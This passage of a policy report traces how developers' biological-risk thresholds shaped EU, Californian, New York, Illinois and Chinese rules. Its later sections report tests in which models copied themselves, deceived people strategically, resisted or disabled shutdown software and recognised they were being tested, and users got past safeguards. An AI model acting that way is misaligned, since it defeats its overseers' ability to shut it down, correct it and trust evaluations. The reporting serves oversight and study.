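| When the policy required protections | Unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold | Once the model had reached the threshold |
| Main evidence | Trial of people planning with an unguarded model, virology tasks, expert questioning | Question sets, SecureBio's tests, ratings by seven experts |
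| Published lines for test scores | For most tests | Human scores only |
| Prospect of reversal | Provisional, with a promise of further evaluation | No stated procedure |

Anthropic's decision mostly followed its policy as written. OpenAI went further than its policy clearly required, because its framework did not provide for treating a model as High without finding that it was. Its decision is therefore a better example of voluntary caution, but a poorer basis for predicting what the company would do next time, because a choice that no rule requires is easier to abandon.

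Anthropic's evidence was also more direct, because its trial, though flawed, measured what people could do with a model without safeguards. OpenAI's experts could give an informed opinion about how much the model would help a novice, but that is weaker evidence than testing novices.

The two determinations do not look fully independent, because SecureBio and Signature Science helped to develop tests for Anthropic and also tested OpenAI's model. This shared expertise is valuable, and few organisations can do the work, but a mistaken assumption about how novices fail could have affected both decisions. A regulator should therefore not count them as two separate confirmations. In 2025 OpenAI summarised SecureBio's results in its own card. SecureBio has since begun to publish its own accounts, such as the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, with a full technical report that gives every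 benchmark score and the methods.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI had little reason to reverse its decision, and its April 2025 framework has no rule for withdrawing a designation. The argument from small gains makes withdrawal even less likely, because a later model would normally have to be less capable than ChatGPT agent to fall below the threshold.

Another developer could reuse the experimental design and two numerical thresholds from Anthropic's trial, though without the full reasoning behind them. It could also take from OpenAI's card the principle that small gains count together, and adapt the card's categories of biological content for its own filters. A developer that borrows from OpenAI also has to decide what a designation covers. OpenAI applied the High label to a "launch", and much of the new danger came from combining a model with search and other tools. A rule that covered only newly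 trained models might miss a similar increase in danger.

The two system cards did not give the probability that either model would help a novice make a working weapon, or specify what result would have persuaded either company that its model had definitely crossed the threshold. A regulator could not use them to rank the two models either. On virology troubleshooting, which both companies tested, Anthropic compared Opus 4 with an expert average of 22.1 per cent, while OpenAI used a human average of 40 per cent. Neither company applied its threshold to the other's model, so it remained unknown whether ChatGPT agent would have needed ASL-3 protections under Anthropic's policy, or whether OpenAI would have rated Opus 4 High.

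## What lawmakers and scientific assessments took from the developers, July 2025 to 2026

Lawmakers left the thresholds to developers instead of choosing between the two companies' versions. The European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois enacted over the following year, call for each developer to write its own, test its models against them and report the results. California and New York also defined how large a catastrophe they wanted to prevent. New York's legislature at first banned the release of models that posed too great a risk, but the state repealed that ban in March 2026.

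### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, and according to the European Commission only a small number of companies provide them. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The code calls for each signatory to adopt a framework that divides risks into tiers.

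Each tier must be measurable and describe what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. The company must justify its tiers, describe the protections each one calls for, and estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has reached. It then decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and assess it again before going ahead.

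The company frameworks follow much the same sequence of threshold, test, decision and safeguard. The Code sets a stricter consequence, because a company may not proceed with a risk it has judged unacceptable, but the company still writes the criteria for acceptability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, fixing the criteria in advance offers some protection because the company cannot simply loosen them when it wants to release a model.

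How much protection this gives depends on how easily the company can change its framework. The Code requires a signatory to have approved its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which would have been too late if the deadline also covers revisions. The Code does not make clear whether it does. It does require the company to explain every update in a changelog and to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the new version within five business days.

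The Code's treatment of uncertainty is closer to Anthropic's rule than to OpenAI's. Signatories must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that underestimate it, and safeguards that fail. A company whose range of possible uplift included its threshold would struggle to show an adequate margin. But the Code does not specify how large the margin should be, just as Anthropic had never specified how far below its threshold was "sufficiently" far.

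The companies could have more trouble with the requirement that tiers be measurable, because their thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A company could meet it with a number, such as the 2.8-fold uplift in Anthropic's trial, but the AI Office would still need to ask why that number was acceptable.

The Code also has a narrower counterpart to the clauses that let Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards if a rival was careless. This exemption covers only the Code's security commitment, and only for models that are less capable than one that anybody can already download.

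### What the Code's drafters could have borrowed

The drafters finished the Code on 10 July 2025, a week before OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, so OpenAI's designation cannot have influenced them. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections seven weeks before the Code was finished, so that decision could have affected the final text. But much of the method was probably older than either decision. The drafters had released a third draft in March 2025, and METR based an early edition of its template for company frameworks on it.

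The independent experts who led the drafting knew about Opus 4, since they name it in their statement, available in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, alongside OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the European market. Only Opus 4 was under precautionary protections, but the experts could group the two models because they were explaining which models the AI Act covers, and coverage does not depend on what a company has concluded about its own model.

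Companies had plenty of opportunity to influence the Code. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters promised to use feedback from workshops with providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. This is good evidence that companies took part, but it does not establish which passages came from their frameworks, since the drafters could have found the same ideas in the Seoul commitments or heard them from the same outside experts.

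### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must also send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to release a model. The report must include the relevant test results, an explanation of how the company scored them, comparisons with human performance where these exist, and at least five random samples from each test. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

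These requirements would have filled several gaps in the system cards of 2025. Anthropic would have had to explain the scoring of its bioweapons acquisition trial, and OpenAI would have had to say what would change its mind about ChatGPT agent. But the Code would probably not have forced Anthropic to settle its provisional decision on Opus 4. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities have stayed the same.

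Only the company and the AI Office see most of this evidence. The Code calls for public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information. Even the AI Office may not see the full case until after the release, because a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days late. A legislature elsewhere building on a European determination might therefore have little more evidence than the public had in 2025.

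The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. The Commission could therefore decide that a signatory's tiers were too lax and replace the company's judgement of what is acceptable with its own.

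### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is unusually clear about what the legislature borrowed from developers. The legislature found that the major developers had already established frontier AI frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

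The findings do not mention Anthropic, OpenAI or any particular model. The legislature cited testimony and an AI policy report, recently released by the governor, as evidence that models were becoming more dangerous. Legislators may have learned of the determinations through either source, but the law refers only to the practice of having frameworks.

The legislature wrote its own definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

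- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures are much lower than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the companies' policies. For weapons, OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps a novice, while California's definition depends on how expert the help is. A model that taught a beginner undergraduate techniques might meet OpenAI's threshold without giving the expert-level assistance that California's definition requires.

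California did make a similar choice about what to compare a model with. Its definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). This has the same effect as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that California copied OpenAI.

A developer with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, tests for those capabilities, and applies safeguards based on the results. The state's definition of a catastrophe does not forbid a company to release a model, and the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to require action.

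An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped the term that came closest to a capability threshold written by the state, though some of its content may remain in the list above.

SB 53 also gave the system card a legal role. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. It would break the law if it announced that a model was below its threshold while knowing otherwise, but not if it made an honest and reasonable mistake.

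The law gives the state few ways to discover a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will review each year which models and developers the law applies to, and recommend changes. Nobody has a similar duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk or to check whether the developers' thresholds are sensible.

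### The ban that New York passed and repealed

New York's legislature had written its own red line in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did the same.

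Both companies had released their products with extra safeguards, so neither company's determination was a model for this ban. A developer could have complied with the ban in the same way, because it applied to the risk of deployment, not the capability alone. The important difference from the company frameworks was that the attorney general could have challenged the developer's judgement in court. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

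The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban first among the differences between the New York and California bills. New York's governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

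New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's SB 53. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a "frontier AI framework" replaced the original "safety and security protocol". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and share a definition of catastrophic risk. New York therefore lowered its threshold for victims from at least 100 to more than 50, but dropped the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the state also removed a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

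The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about industry best practice almost word for word, so it is good evidence of California's influence but should not count as a second independent decision to borrow from the companies. New York can also fine a developer for not following its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original maximums.

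### Illinois and the compliance audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the bill became law that summer. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as generally following those of California and New York, but with an added requirement that large developers be independently audited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that these audits are annual and begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. LegiScan gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 2028, perhaps because the audits start then.

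The auditors Illinois requires will determine whether developers follow their stated protocols, according to the law firm Akerman, which notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify this. Anthropic had already promised this kind of outside review, and Illinois made it compulsory for Anthropic's competitors too.

An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people approved the release. A threshold of "meaningful" assistance is much harder to audit, because the auditor must first decide what the company meant. A developer could also pass every audit with a threshold so high that no model would reach it before causing a disaster.

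Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This should make determinations from many companies easier to collect but not to compare, because each company will still apply its own threshold. The law also lets developers comply by following a federal standard, but only if that standard imposes equivalent duties on risk assessment and independent audits. The corresponding provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting.

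### How scientific assessments used the determinations

Scientific assessors described the evidence and did not need to adopt anyone's threshold. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, noted the companies' precautionary safeguards in an October 2025 update and again in its February 2026 edition. The 2026 edition records that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

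The report accurately describes what the companies did and why, without turning "cannot rule out" into a finding that the models had the capability. Someone could still read it as such a finding, because a statement sounds better established in an international scientific report than in a company's system card. The report summarises existing research and does not test models itself, so citing it alongside the system cards adds no new evidence about what Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could do.

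Bengio, who worked on the report, also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter. The Code and the report both give thresholds a central role, but this overlap makes their agreement weaker evidence of a scientific consensus than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The UK AI Security Institute was more closely involved because it had tested the companies' models. If it cited either company's determination, it would partly be repeating its own work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 based its account of biological capability mainly on the institute's own tests and on comparisons with human experts. A regulator can learn more about capability from these measurements than from company labels, because the institute can apply the same test to models from different developers.

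### Whether the companies' lines became law

The table separates the three things that lawmakers could have taken from the companies.

| Text | Who writes the threshold | Who decides whether a model crosses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | The state | The developer, then possibly a court | No deployment |
| EU Code, July 2025 | The developer, under general criteria | The developer, reporting to the AI Office | No release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable |
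| SB 53, September 2025 | The developer, guided by the state's definition of catastrophe | The developer, with a public summary | The developer's own safeguards |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The developer's own safeguards, with penalties for not following its framework |
| SB 315, summer 2026 | The developer | The developer, with audits of compliance | The developer's own safeguards |

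The simplest interpretation is that lawmakers adopted the companies' method and left them to set the thresholds. This arguably understates what happened, because if the law requires a company to comply with its own framework, the company has in effect written its own law.

Enforcing each company's own promises does not create a common red line, although the objection is right about the effect on each company. Suppose two developers set the same threshold and get the same inconclusive test result. The first has promised to add safeguards unless it can rule out the capability, the second only once tests show the capability is present. If both release their models without safeguards, New York could penalise the first developer but not the second, even though the models are equally dangerous. This gives developers that want to avoid penalties a reason to promise less.

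Such laws could also hold Anthropic to a decision like the one on Opus 4 more firmly than OpenAI to one like its designation of ChatGPT agent. Only Anthropic's policy clearly required the protections, so if OpenAI dropped its designation, a prosecutor would find it harder to show that the company had broken a promise.

Developers can also change their commitments. California and New York require a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but the company does not need the state's approval. The states can therefore enforce a threshold only until the company replaces it. The Commission has more power because it can examine whether the new criteria satisfy the AI Act.

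The companies' decisions could gain wider legal force by becoming normal practice. The EU Code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks, and California's law requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. If most developers did the same, a company that waited for proof of the capability would have to explain why. The practice would then be a general expectation, even if no government had endorsed the two companies' judgements about particular models. But the standard can also weaken if companies all become less cautious, because it depends on what they accept.

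Two bills from 2026 would give governments more control over the frameworks. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the lead sponsor of the original RAISE Act, introduced one in May (New York State Senate, 2026). It would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That wording is close to that of the ban New York had repealed two months earlier, but the state would have to consider industry best practices when writing the standards.

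The other is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but developers would still choose their own risk thresholds. Licensed independent organisations would assess whether the very largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a very useful model could be acceptable even if a less useful model that was equally dangerous would not be.

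## Chinese risk frameworks and the search for common thresholds, since July 2025

Chinese companies make many of the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A shared limit on dangerous capabilities would have a large gap if these companies ignored it. In July 2025, the month OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent as High, the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI published results from a framework with its own red lines. Neither organisation could make developers comply with it. As of early December 2026, no Chinese company appears to have announced that its own model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

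### Yellow lines and red lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) describes the framework's three zones for models. A green-zone model can have an ordinary release, followed only by continuous monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk. The developer can then resume, as at OpenAI's Critical level, so this red line is not an absolute prohibition.

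A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could contribute to it. Researchers place these lines by looking at how people can use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do. For a deliberate epidemic, for example, the scenario might combine a model that corrects mistakes in virology experiments, a person who wants to cause an outbreak, and access without checks on users. In principle, the same ability could count as more dangerous in an open-weight model than in one a company runs on its own servers.

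The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law*, which presents it as a way to "complement and extend" existing frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is direct evidence that Chinese researchers borrowed from an American developer. But the paper appeared in December 2024, five months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections, so they borrowed from the policy, not from a determination made under it.

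### The evaluation of 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested eight Chinese and ten Western models that were available by 10 July 2025. They included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, but not Claude Opus 4. ChatGPT agent was not included because it came out a week after that date.

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models below the yellow line |
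| Copying itself without permission | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Deceiving people strategically | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone, because one model's capability cannot settle it |

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer.

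Like the companies' precautionary designations, the biological result rests on what could not be ruled out, but it is weaker. Anthropic could not rule out the dangerous capability itself, whereas the laboratory could not rule out only that models had crossed an early-warning threshold. The laboratory said that any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper tests. Because the result covers most of 18 very different models, it also gives a regulator little idea which of them to worry about.

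The laboratory later extended its tests to agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the contact did not seem to make them less safe. Concordia built a separate service that tracks the risks of models from both countries. In an earlier edition, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that the GPT and Claude families had kept a consistently low "risk index" in every field, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had risen and then fallen in biological risk. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies treating their models as dangerous. The difference is probably because Concordia also scored how safely a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model could do without its safeguards.

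Concordia launched a second version of the service in July 2026. The following month it announced in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". This is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a capability-threshold determination, but it came from an outside evaluator and committed no developer to anything.

### Industry promises and official rules

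In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found them very similar to the Seoul commitments, which only one Chinese company, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), had signed at the summit. Under both, companies promise to test for severe threats, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and have internal bodies responsible for safety. Singer does not list thresholds for intolerable risk, the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, as a shared element.

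The government's main statement on such risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee and the national computer emergency centre published version 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that this version added the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons and a risk-grading scheme that each industry's regulator was supposed to adapt. The framework was not binding. Its many contributors included Alibaba and Huawei, and industry also contributed to the EU code.

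A third version followed in September 2026 and covers models that deceive evaluators or conceal their capabilities. However, it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose findings appear in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users.

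The Cyberspace Administration's 2026 requirements focus on control. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes rules for AI agents that the Administration issued in May with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, add that the Administration has recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. The Administration and the planning agency have also sent officials to AI companies to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

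A draft from the Ministry of Commerce comes closer to a state-written capability threshold. In October 2026 the ministry proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Companies could still build such tools and use them in China. An analyst they quote sees the plan partly as a way to keep control of strategic technology, so foreign governments might hesitate to treat it as a shared safety rule.

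China also lacks a central body to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 it set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models. More than a year later, Lee and Hedlin still found no specialised central agency. Much of the technical expertise was in private institutes that could not demand access to a company's best models.

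### What Chinese developers disclose

Some companies test for these dangers without telling the public. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* that DeepSeek had run such tests internally. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, link this secrecy to the authorities' caution, which leads companies to keep risk information confidential. A company that has published no determination may therefore still have found dangerous capabilities.

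SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those results had appeared by launch. Even tests for rude or toxic answers counted. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies, and the share may be higher among flagship models alone. But it also found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of an advanced text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together, and that finding doesn't depend on how many models are counted.

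Published policies were also scarce. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with frontier safety frameworks, none of them Chinese.

Chinese developers began to change their practice in 2026, mostly because of cyberattacks. In August, Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 while it reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia researcher who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for withholding a model's weights. In November, Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced offensive abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship.

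These decisions had consequences like those of a determination, but no finding accompanied them. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 rivalled the best Western models in cybersecurity but did not announce that the model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic then claimed that it had, as Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, predicted in November that the cyber and then the biological ability of models "will reach a threshold" where harm becomes possible.

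The public record on biology consists mostly of outsiders' complaints. Moonshot reviewed its Kimi models after researchers got them to explain how to produce biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. The incident shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much the answers would have helped a novice.

Companies have also started to hire independent testers. DeepSeek paid Concordia to assess the August version of its V4 Pro model and agreed not to review, change or veto the conclusions. The assessment appeared in late November 2026. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that V4 Pro had a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its makers, though it sometimes resisted being shut down. The August version was much safer than the April one, but skilled users could get round the safeguards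 that made it safer.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested a smaller DeepSeek model without the company's help. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Researchers at Fudan University found that both Chinese and Western models can recognise tests, which makes reassuring results for either group harder to trust.

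### DeepSeek's levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the company will place every new model at one of three levels in each field by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Level | Where the model stands | What DeepSeek must do |
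|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | May release the weights |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the best models of any kind | Analyse how close the model is to a red line, apply strict safeguards, test an open-weight model without guardrails, and get approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the best models of any kind | Keep the weights private unless the same analysis shows a documented safety margin |

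DeepSeek will not release a model at any level if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and staff and can invite outside experts. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, DeepSeek judges its own product.

DeepSeek's levels avoid the vagueness of "meaningful" assistance, because anyone can run the same test on two models and see which does better. But the levels shift as competitors release stronger models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a biology test and the best closed models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is at L2. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, an identical DeepSeek model would be at L1, even though it would be just as dangerous.

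OpenAI fixed its baseline at 2021 to prevent this kind of drift. DeepSeek could reply that a model weaker than one already in circulation adds little danger, and OpenAI makes the same argument in its clause about careless rivals. The argument fails if the first release was a mistake, since every later company can then point to it. DeepSeek plans to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which could catch the problem if the company gives the cumulative measure real weight.

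The levels also don't measure how dangerous the comparison models are. If the strongest open-weight model could already help novices as much as Anthropic feared Opus 4 might, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model as L1. The red line is meant to set an absolute limit, but the analysis is required only from L2 upwards, and 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify the safety margin.

DeepSeek promises that each model's published documentation will confirm the assessment, summarise the results and explain the decision to release. This could produce the first regular determinations by a Chinese developer, though the list of required contents does not include the level itself.

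### One biological threshold from each side

OpenAI's High threshold and Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line make a useful comparison, because both led to an uncertain biological finding in July 2025.

| | OpenAI's High | Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Meaningful" help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | A concrete scenario that could contribute to an unacceptable outcome |
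| Tests | Question sets, outside experts and a quiz for novices | Correcting laboratory protocols, and questions about hazardous knowledge |
| Refusals | Most capability tests used versions with weakened safeguards | The tests of knowledge also measured how often models refused |
| Finding | No definitive evidence, but treated as High | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
| Consequence | Safeguards that OpenAI applied to its own product | Safeguards that the laboratory recommended for other companies' products |

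The difference over refusals matters most for open-weight models. Refusals offer some protection while the developer controls the model, but someone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A common threshold would need separate measures of a model's knowledge and its rate of refusal.

The consequences of crossing a threshold are also hard to transfer to open-weight models, because OpenAI's classifiers and account bans don't work on a model running on somebody else's computer. Steven Adler, who led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, raised this problem after the Opus 4 decision in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, published by Homeland Security News Wire. He treats the decision as an early warning that freely downloadable models would soon have similar abilities. For an open-weight developer, the equivalent of ASL-3 protections may be withholding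 the weights.

### Whether the two sides are converging

Chinese researchers acknowledged borrowing from Anthropic's policy, and Shanghai AI Laboratory ran some of its tests with Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute. In September 2026, Z.ai and Concordia produced a framework for open-weight releases with green, yellow and red zones. Lee and Hedlin describe the yellow zone as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or use only through the company's servers while the company assesses the weights. According to a Concordia AI transcript, its founder, Brian Tse, told the Seoul summit in 2024 that uncertainty justified precaution and an urgent search for international red lines. In 2026 he still thought that Chinese and American experts largely agreed about the risks but ranked and described them differently.

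Each side's actions reflect those different priorities. Anthropic and OpenAI first restricted models because of biology, whereas Chinese companies first did so because of cyberattacks, and the Cyberspace Administration's rules for agents focus on keeping them under control. Chinese policymakers also value open weights. If keeping a model closed were the only safe response to crossing a common biological threshold, that threshold would burden DeepSeek much more than OpenAI.

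Distrust may be a bigger obstacle to common thresholds than wording. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* records that when Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives called for slower development in September 2026, *China Daily* compared their plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". A threshold that Anthropic wrote, tested and applied would be open to the same objection even if the biology behind it were sound. Officials in Washington might be just as reluctant to rely on a determination by DeepSeek, since *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes advanced Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to US national security.

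Government tests could reduce the need for that trust. In July 2026, NIST (2026) published an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that placed American and Chinese models on one scale of general capability. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-scoring model solves half the tasks, the higher-scoring one would solve about 91 per cent. NIST also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

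With a common scale, the models can be compared without relying on either developer's label. The scale doesn't measure uplift in biology, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether a model was High or in the yellow zone. The results also come from an agency of one of the two rival governments. Before a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries would share their methods for evaluating advanced models. Neither government mentioned this in its statement afterwards.

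## How biological designations became routine, August 2025 to 2026

The companies that made the 2025 determinations were the first to follow them. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 protections and referred readers to its decision on Opus 4 for the reasons. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent" (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons.

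### The determinations after July 2025

The table lists these three companies' determinations and separates what each company found from what it presumed or carried over from an earlier model.

| Date | Model | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Reached the early-warning alert for CBRN uplift 1 | Alert found, threshold itself not ruled out |
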